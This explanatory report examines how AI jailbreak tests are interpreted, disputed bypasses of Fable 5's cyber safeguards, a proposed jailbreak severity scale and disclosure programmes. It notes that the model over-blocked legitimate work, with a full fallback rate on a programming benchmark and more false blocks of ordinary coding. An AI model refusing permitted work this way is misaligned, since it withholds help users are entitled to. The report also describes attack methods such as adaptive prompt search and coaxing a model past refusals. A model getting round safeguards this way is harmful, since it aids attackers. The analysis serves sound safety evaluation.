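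The bound also holds only if the grader recognises every harmful answer. If it recognises only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s). For 3,000 trials, a grader that misses half the harmful answers at random would raise the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the grader consistently misses one type of answer, such as those that open with a refusal, the test sets no limit on how often that type occurs.

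The partner's ranking of the models is also hard to interpret without the number of requests each model complied with. Suppose that Fable 5 complied with none of 300 requests and another model complied with three of 300. If the two were equally robust, all three compliant responses would come from the same model one time in four (2 × 0.5³), so the difference would be weak evidence that Fable 5 was more robust.

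### Why 3,000 prompts may count as 30

Suppose the partner tried each of the 30 jailbreaks on 100 requests. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% only if the 3,000 results were independent, and they almost certainly weren't. If a classifier has learned to recognise a particular jailbreak, it will probably block that jailbreak on all 100 requests, so the last 99 trials add little information.

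A standard correction divides the number of trials by a factor that depends on how similar the results for one jailbreak are:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per jailbreak, and ρ runs from 0, if the results are unrelated, to 1, if a jailbreak always works or always fails. For 3,000 trials with m = 100, the approximate bounds are:

| ρ | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
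|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The bottom row of the table counts each jailbreak as one trial, so the sample size is 30. The bound is then an upper limit on the share of similar jailbreaks that would work. The Italian study used six templates, so the same reasoning gives a bound of 39%, even though the study included 4,400 cybersecurity prompts.

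A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, because every jailbreak scores zero. The partner's results for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 might help. If a few jailbreaks produced most of the harmful answers from those models, the bound for Fable 5 should be closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

There is some evidence that a few known jailbreaks did work on Fable 5. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on the model at launch. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

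The catalogue must therefore contain at least 130 jailbreaks. If it contained exactly 130 and a tester picked 30 at random, the tester would miss all 11 working ones about 5% of the time. If it contained 300, the chance would be about 31%. The partner could have accurately recorded zero compliance even if all 11 of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on cyber requests.

Hall doesn't say what the jailbreaks unlocked or how 0DIN judged success. Researchers report jailbreaks to 0DIN for rewards, so some may not have been public. 0DIN also sells a tool for this kind of testing, which gives it a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Anthropic suspended access to the model a few days after launch, and Hall expected the number of jailbreaks to rise when it returned.

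All these bounds assume that the 30 jailbreaks are a random sample of some larger group, such as the jailbreaks public in June 2026, and they apply only to that group. A jailbreak invented in July had no chance of being in the sample, so the bounds put no limit on its success rate.

### Attackers who change the prompt

A fixed suite doesn't reword a question after the model refuses, as a person who wants the answer would. The Italian institute compared fixed templates with two methods in which another AI model writes the prompts. One makes a single attempt at rewording each request persuasively. The other is adaptive: it tries several versions and uses the target's answers to improve them.

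| Share of attempts with harmful answers | Opus 4.8, all subjects | Opus 4.8, cyber | Fable 5, all subjects | Fable 5, cyber |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 7.0% | 0.42% | 0% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 11.4% | 5.02% | 0.6% |

Across all subjects, adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 about 140 times as often per attempt as the fixed templates did. The comparison favours adaptive search because one attempt can include many prompts, but a real attacker can also try many prompts.

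By the June count, 247 of the 477 successful adaptive attacks on Fable 5 succeeded at the first step. Long searches were often unnecessary because prompts written for the particular request worked with little or no chance to learn from refusals.

Fable 5 did well on cybersecurity even under adaptive search, giving four harmful answers to about 730 requests. Testing Opus 4.8 with fixed prompts alone would have made it seem far safer than it was. It gave harmful answers to only one in 200 of the fixed cyber prompts, but to more than one in nine of the same requests under adaptive search.

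An average compliance rate can also be low when one jailbreak is highly effective. If the partner's suite had included a 31st jailbreak that worked 90% of the time, the overall rate would have been only 2.9% (0.9/31), but an attacker who knew which jailbreak to use would still usually have succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested the final launch safeguards and within hours found a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions. This is compatible with the partner's zero-compliance result, because the institute's experts developed their own attack, while the partner used 30 published ones. A new attack can work on most questions even when all the published ones fail. The two testers may also have asked different questions and judged the answers differently.

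The institute's result is more relevant to assessing the risk from a determined attacker. It shows that experts could quickly find at least one bypass, a possibility that no number of failed public jailbreaks could rule out.

### Other reasons for a zero

Developers can train on published jailbreaks. Anthropic altered its training examples to imitate the jailbreaks that concerned it most, and some of the partner's 30 jailbreaks may have closely resembled them. A tester could check for this by reporting separate scores for jailbreaks published before and after the developer collected its training data.

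A classifier that blocked every request would also show zero compliance. Fable 5 came close to doing this on some kinds of work. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate for the model on ProgramBench, a test of programming ability. If Fable 5 blocks every request of some type, zero compliance with harmful requests of that type doesn't show that it can distinguish them from harmless ones.

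Franco concludes from the Italian study that much of Fable 5's apparent strength against adaptive search came from declining to reply. Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 44% of the persuasive and adaptive attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the adaptive attempts that got a reply, the two models gave harmful answers at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

The study sent only harmful requests, so its figures can't show whether Fable 5 would refuse harmless ones just as often. Franco says the study did not model production safeguards such as output filters. The API for Fable 5 refuses flagged requests by default, so some of the empty replies may have been classifier blocks. The published figures don't separate these from the model's own refusals.

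A request may also fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The model's refusal training may be enough to stop an old jailbreak, or an elaborate disguise may confuse the model so much that its answer is useless. Anthropic chose achievable tasks for its main red-team tests, but doesn't say whether the partner did the same.

The best check would be to send the same prompts to Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the cyber safeguards. Suppose Mythos 5 gave harmful answers to 1,000 of 3,000 prompts and Fable 5 gave none. The extra safeguards would have stopped 1,000 harmful answers, and if those prompts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the safeguards' miss rate. If Mythos 5 also gave no harmful answers, the test would show nothing about what the safeguards added.

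Single-turn tests also leave out long agentic tasks such as those in ExploitBench, where the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to fire. Zero compliance in a single-turn test is evidence that the classifiers flag plain and familiar requests for exploits, but it doesn't show how much of an exploit an agent could build before the classifiers block it.

If Fable 5 blocks a request and Opus 4.8 answers it as a fallback, Fable 5 has not complied, but the user may still have received harmful help. Anthropic doesn't say whether the partner tested with fallbacks off or graded Opus's answers too.

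### What the zero does show

With those qualifications, the partner's result is good evidence that 30 published jailbreaks, used unmodified, no longer worked on its cyber requests. The fall in 0DIN's count from 130 to 11 over three models also suggests that old jailbreaks were becoming less effective, though not that all of them had stopped working.

Resistance to public jailbreaks makes casual misuse harder. A person who copies a jailbreak from a website and adds a harmful question will probably fail, and must develop a new method or find someone who has one. Public techniques deserve attention because anyone can obtain them, and Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives them the maximum score for discoverability.

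The added effort fits Anthropic's aim. Anthropic said in the launch post that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, but wanted any that remained to take enough time and effort that it could detect and stop them before people used them at scale. The zero-compliance result supports the claim that jailbreaking is harder for attackers who put in almost no effort. Measuring how much harder it is for skilled attackers requires tests that record how many hours they needed.

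A fixed suite also makes a good regression test, because the tester can send the same prompts to each new version. If the compliance rate rises from zero to 1%, a suite of 300 independent prompts has a 95% chance of eliciting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Adaptive tests are harder to repeat exactly. In the Italian study, the success rate of the single persuasive rewording rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, it rose from zero to 1.2%. But the institute had also changed the model that wrote the prompts, so a better attacker could explain part of the increase. Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size and says rerunning Fable 5 with the new attacker would settle the question.

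Regression tests matter because Anthropic has changed its safeguards since the partner tested them. It added a classifier when it brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, and it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The zero-compliance result from June doesn't automatically apply to either system. A test suite also becomes outdated as people publish new jailbreaks, so testers should keep the old prompts for comparison and report results for new ones separately.

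### What to report beside a zero

A developer could give readers what they need to interpret a zero-compliance result without revealing any request or jailbreak. The figures in this example are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Launch safeguards, tested through the API on 5 June with fallbacks off |
| Size and structure | 30 jailbreaks, each tried once on the same 100 requests; none worked on any request |
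| Grading | Any step useful to an attacker counts as harmful; experts read 300 complete answers, including apparent refusals |
| Same prompts without the classifiers | 900 of 3,000 answers harmful |
| Similar but harmless requests | 40 of 300 blocked |
| Adaptive attack | Two specialists, 80 hours in total; first harmful answer after six hours |

A reader could then see that the classifiers had stopped 900 harmful answers and blocked 13% of similar harmless requests, and that a specialist had needed six hours to get past them.

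## Known bypasses and how their severity is judged

A confirmed bypass shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how much harm could result. Two bypasses were reported within days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026. Anthropic said one was not a jailbreak. The other led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for more than two weeks.

Anyone triaging such a report can start with five questions:

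| Question | Evidence that can answer it | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the safeguarded model write the output? | The response's record of which model answered | The report concerns another model |
| Did the policy mean to block it? | The policy in force on that date | The classifier did its job, though the policy may have a gap |
| Does it exceed what other tools give? | The same task, given to weaker models and public tools | The bypass adds little risk |
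| Does the technique work on other tasks? | Trials on a range of blocked tasks | It is a task-specific jailbreak |
| Can someone else repeat it? | An independent trial on the same version | It was a fluke, or the developer has repaired it |

Anthropic uses similar distinctions to sort jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets help with ambiguous requests, or answers that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. On 30 June, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. That is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's tests before launch, in which the model sometimes took several malicious steps in a row, unless Anthropic meant only reports from the public.

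### The Pliny dispute

Pliny the Liberator is the online name of a person known for jailbreaking AI models. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Pliny announced on X that the model had been "liberated", according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to draw out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was screenshots and a text that Pliny presented as Fable 5's system prompt.

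Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. It also argued that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers in place. It said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

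The fallback to Opus 4.8 could explain the outputs from another model, because a screenshot can omit the notice of the switch. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, since Anthropic did not name the other model. Anthropic could look up the conversations in its stored traffic, but outsiders had only the screenshots and Anthropic's account of them. SecurityWeek reported both sides without running its own test.

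Only the material on cybersecurity and chemistry, and perhaps explosives, is relevant to the dispute. The system prompt is not, because Anthropic publishes those prompts, and psychological manipulation is outside the areas that the cyber and biology classifiers cover. To assess the relevant material, a specialist would need the full answers and would have to compare them with what a search engine or an older model provides.

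Anthropic used a narrow definition of a jailbreak, telling SecurityWeek that a true one must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But refusal training is a safeguard too, and someone who talks the model out of a refusal has bypassed it, even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic would have been clearer if it had accepted that Pliny got past one layer and disputed how much that mattered.

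Pliny could have settled most of this by giving complete transcripts to a trusted third party, who could repeat the prompts and have experts read the answers in private. Without that, the public evidence doesn't establish a bypass of the classifiers or rule one out, since Anthropic itself conducted the usage review it cites.

### The Amazon report

Amazon is one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

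The US government learned of the report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive citing national security authorities. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

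Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to review a codebase and fix it. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed had prompted the directive. The company described the flaws involved as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass.

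Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in that statement. It disclosed the code on 30 June, when it announced Fable 5's return. Anyone who read only the first account would have thought the model had merely found flaws, and finding flaws is much easier to defend as routine security work.

### Was the withdrawal justified?

Government officials have said little in public about their reasons. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the concern as straightforward: if people can jailbreak a frontier model into producing offensive cyber capabilities, those capabilities may reach an adversary.

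There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on that concern. Fable 5 had the same weights as a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell without safeguards, so the public's protection depended on those safeguards working. A government that learns of a bypass can't know on the first day whether it is narrow. If this one had worked on other tasks, attackers could have used it for as long as access continued. AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk areas.

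The directive was nonetheless a poor fit for the problem. A bypass of Fable 5's cyber classifiers gives no obvious reason to restrict Mythos 5, which Anthropic had supplied to its Glasswing partners without those classifiers. The partners, who were using Mythos 5 to defend software, lost access too. The directive also treated foreign nationals as the risk, though American criminals can use the same jailbreak.

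Anthropic objected mainly to the standard and the procedure. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so treating any such jailbreak as grounds for a recall would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with transparent rules and decisions based on technical facts. Although the company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, its complaint about procedure is hard to dismiss because a developer can't repair a fault that the government hasn't described.

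### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's strongest evidence came from giving the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results make it unlikely that the outputs in the report gave an attacker anything new, but they show less about the prompting technique. Anthropic described the flaws as simple, so weaker models could be expected to find them. If the same prompting had also worked on harder code, Fable 5 might have found flaws that the other models would miss, since its underlying model had clearly beaten Opus 4.8 at finding flaws in the OSS-Fuzz test.

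A more direct test would apply Amazon's technique to programs containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and record whether the classifiers intervene. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models. But its published evidence concerns the flaws Amazon happened to report, and it did not publish how many attempts the other models needed or how much guidance they had.

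It is similarly unclear whether Anthropic meant to block the output. Anthropic called the case borderline and said that the technique had reached one behaviour inside the safety margin. That fairly describes finding simple flaws, but the exploit code is harder to classify, because the policy Anthropic published after the relaunch lists exploit development as high-risk work to block. The code isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it only proves in a few lines that a flaw is real, which may be acceptable, or takes control of a machine, which is not.

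*Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post from a company that offers these models, names deep vulnerability research as the most important ability to keep from adversaries. This supports judging a bypass by the difficulty of the work it gets the model to do. By that standard, a bypass that produces only a list of known, minor flaws is not a serious failure.

### How Fable 5 returned

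On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that, according to Poireault, operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The fix came less than three weeks after the directive, and it wrongly blocks ordinary coding more often than before.

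Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, had tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they agree both are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and no CAISI document supports it. If CAISI did think that highly of the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers got past, it may have shared Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor.

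Some later accounts claimed more than Anthropic had. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, and the Miami Herald reported that CAISI had tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted. In its announcement, Anthropic presents the 99% figure as a result of the new classifier and does not attribute it to CAISI.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on X on 1 July that officials had approved Fable 5's return. According to the Miami Herald, he wrote that the government had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks to analyse and approve the model. He didn't explain in the post what had worried officials or what test the model had to pass, so another developer could learn very little from the episode about which bypass would lead to the next withdrawal.

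### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It took the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

Anthropic and OpenAI both doubt that developers can make their models immune to jailbreaks, which is why such a scale is needed. Resilient Cyber also cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal mathematics. It doesn't show how long someone would need to find a bypass or what they would gain from it.

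The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. It runs from CJS-0, for purely informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and the levels in between are low, medium and high. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means between three and five, a critical jailbreak is 27 to 125 times as serious as a low one. The level depends on four scores:

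| Axis | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output as good as an expert's, or help that greatly speeds up experts | Output that existing tools can match, or that needs an expert to sort good from bad |
| Breadth | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works on the first or second try, with the model doing most of the work | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
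| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak can score high on the first and low on the second. It might, for example, produce exploits that impress experts, even though an experienced prompter would need a week to operate it.

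If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, the developer has no quick way to fix it, or it becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed finding.

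Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. Suppose for simplicity that all four axes run from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack, but is hard to find and use, might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. One that gives slight help with a few tasks, but is public and easy to use, might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. A state's intelligence service would care only about the first, since it can put in the effort. Reviewers can choose to correct this by raising a level.

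Developers also find it hard to judge how discoverable a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that only one honest researcher has reported can look obscure even if criminals found it earlier and kept quiet. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, links the case to Claude Opus and states that criminals had begun to test and spread the jailbreak.

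A tool of this kind changes two of the scores, because its buyers don't need to discover the technique and may not need any skill at prompting. The reports concern other Claude models, and some versions of Opus had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests, so the case isn't evidence that Fable 5's classifiers failed.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, the logging-software flaw from 2021. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model can. The jailbreak gets a severe rating because it gives an attacker a way into a vast number of systems that nobody else knows how to enter.

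If the same jailbreak happens today, the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0, because everyone in the field knows about Log4Shell and every scanner detects it. The rating changes even though the model does the same thing, because its output is compared with what is already known at the time. SecurityBrief New Zealand said this shifting baseline matters when judging whether a jailbreak creates genuinely new risk.

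A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the graders used for comparison. If a developer reports that its jailbreaks averaged CJS-3 last year and CJS-1 this year, its safeguards may have improved, or other companies may have released stronger models.

The example also shows why reviewers sometimes need to raise the floor. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero for breadth, which would hold down the rating of a jailbreak that found only Log4Shell in 2021, even though Log4Shell was among the most dangerous flaws ever found in common software. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the level for a new, critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

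### Who sets the baseline

By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon case gave no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0. The technique found several flaws, which would normally earn points for breadth, but the other axes don't count when the capability gain is zero. The rating therefore depends entirely on one comparison, which the developer ran in this case.

The rule that nobody may lower the calculated level doesn't prevent this. It stops a company from calculating CJS-3 and then lowering it to CJS-1, but not from starting with a low score for capability gain. An outside reviewer should therefore examine that score most closely, including which models the company tried, how many attempts they had, and whether anyone told them where the flaw was, since a flaw is far easier to find when you already know which file contains it.

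It is also unclear which rival models belong in the comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a nonprofit that Gleave runs, tested what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it reliably jailbroke SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

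If a new bypass of Fable 5 gives help that a jailbroken Gemini would also give, an attacker with $300 gains little from it, which is a reason to score it low. But if every developer reasons this way, the industry's weakest safeguards determine how seriously everyone else takes a failure. Each company could rate its own bypass as harmless because the others have bypasses too.

The Log4Shell example avoids this difficulty because scanners are legal, public and meant for the purpose. A fair rule might count such tools, along with models that help when asked plainly, and list jailbroken models separately. Graders' reports could then distinguish a bypass that adds nothing beyond ordinary tools from one that adds nothing only because another company's safeguards are also broken. A government would probably respond differently to the two.

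### Minor bypasses that add up

Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers can raise a jailbreak's severity level when it links with other open findings and the combined risk is materially worse. This applies when, for example, one researcher finds a way to make a model identify flaws, another finds a way to make it write exploits, and neither technique is alarming by itself.

However, the reviewers have to notice the connection. If the first finding scored CJS-0 in July and the second arrives in October, someone must remember the first and test the two together. Reviewers are unlikely to know about both if the findings concern different companies' models. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping CJS-0 findings open and testing each new technique together with the old ones.

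The scale is less suited to attacks that use only requests the policy permits. In Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1, a second model turned permitted answers into working exploits. Anthropic had not meant to block those answers, so a reviewer might never open a severity assessment. To catch such an attack, the reviewer would have to rate what the attacker ended up with rather than any single answer.

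Resilient Cyber makes a different criticism, based on two decades of experience with CVSS. Critics of CVSS complain that its scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected computer is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak scale will need the same kind of context, because jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's production systems.

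That argument is strongest when an outsider hijacks somebody else's AI agent. The attacker in the misuse these classifiers are meant to stop is usually the customer and can choose the best tools available, so where the jailbreak was first reported matters less. Evidence of real attacks is more useful. Anthropic considers it at the top of the scale, where its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

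### Should developers grade their own failures?

It makes sense for the developer to assess a bypass first, because it has the conversation records, knows which classifier should have fired and can start a repair within hours. But it also has an incentive to rate the failure as minor. Companies advertise how well their models withstand red teams, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that admitting to a universal jailbreak would hurt a company's reputation. A written record of a known danger could also help people sue the company later.

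Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FAR.AI's contacts at the companies listen, but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to fix them. One developer may put a finding in its top category while another shows little interest in it. They welcome the CJS scale and want companies to let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. It could still act immediately, but outsiders would be able to see if it repeatedly rated findings too low.

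Resilient Cyber goes further and proposes that an independent body take over the scale, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP has been developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities of all kinds. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies also have representatives in the project.

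In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

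The Forum's involvement brings in OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named among its partners on the earlier draft. This reduces the risk that each company will invent its own scale. The grading still wouldn't be independent, because the companies being graded also support the organisation that proposed the rules. CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could provide some independence by running the comparison with weaker models, the step that most affects the rating. Anthropic has already promised to share new safeguards with US government testers after significant jailbreaks.

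### A scale for biology

The CJS scale covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want equivalents for other catastrophic risks, and suggest that a biology rubric could draw on SecureBio's BioTIER test. BioTIER could help graders decide whether a model should have answered. It would not by itself show whether the answer was correct, or how much it would help someone make a weapon.

Two of the CJS rules would transfer badly to biology. A cyber technique that works on only one flaw gets no points for breadth, but a biological jailbreak that works for only one pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Comparison with other tools is also harder in biology. A cyber grader can give eight models the same flaw and check which exploits work, while a biology grader would have to collect dangerous answers from eight models and ask experts to judge them without a laboratory test.

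Publishing the comparison would also be risky, because attackers could use it to find the models that answered. A biology scale would probably need a small group of cleared experts who publish the level and the general reasons for it, but not the comparison. Their independence would matter more than in cybersecurity, because the public would have to take more on trust.

### How outsiders report a bypass

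When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may share their findings with other affected companies, and may publish them once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the programme markedly more transparent than usual. Its effect on security is unknown, because there are no public figures on how many reports it has received, how Anthropic rated them or how long repairs took.

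The rules for biological and chemical jailbreaks are much stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for them, but researchers have to apply, sign an NDA and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. Anthropic also forbids them to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without permission. Keeping the prompts secret is sensible, since a working jailbreak for weapons is itself dangerous. But a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed protects the company more than the public, and it may keep a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

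Google and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that these problems need long-term work across disciplines, and relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak technique rather than a single bad answer. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks once given a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's designated address about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

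Software security has an older arrangement that avoids many of these problems. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of flaws, alerted every affected company and given it a limited time to make repairs before publication, so no company can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though it works only if the developers respond.

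### Bypasses and repairs since July 2026

A case from the autumn shows why reporters want to check fixes themselves. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, a researcher working with colleagues from CERT described seven ways to jailbreak language models in July. The models gave recipes for firebombs and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Two of the seven jailbreaks worked on Claude, and the researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved.

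A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, the researcher retested one of the two and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher also complains that Anthropic did not answer later messages. If this account is right, either the repair never worked or a later change undid it, and rerunning the original prompts on each new version would have revealed the problem.

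The report's severity is harder to judge because iGuRu.gr doesn't identify the Claude model or specify which of the dangerous answers came from Claude. Providing a firebomb recipe would be a failure of refusal training on a subject outside the biology and cyber classifiers, and such recipes are easy to find elsewhere. Detailed help with uranium enrichment would be far more serious.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported at the start of August that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They don't say how much effort it took or when it was fixed. Days earlier, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* had listed the same model as one of two that FAR.AI's attacks did not reliably break. Both results can be correct, because a different attacker may have had a better method or more time.

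The public evidence on the newest models from OpenAI and Google consists more of success rates than of individual reports. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. Neon's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success on chemical weapons would be about 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon.

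These rates let readers compare models, but they can't replace a severity rating because they don't measure how useful the answers were. They also don't show how quickly either company fixes a bypass after learning of it. To show that, a developer would have to publish three dates for each serious bypass: when it received the report, when the fix went live, and when someone last confirmed that the original prompts no longer worked.
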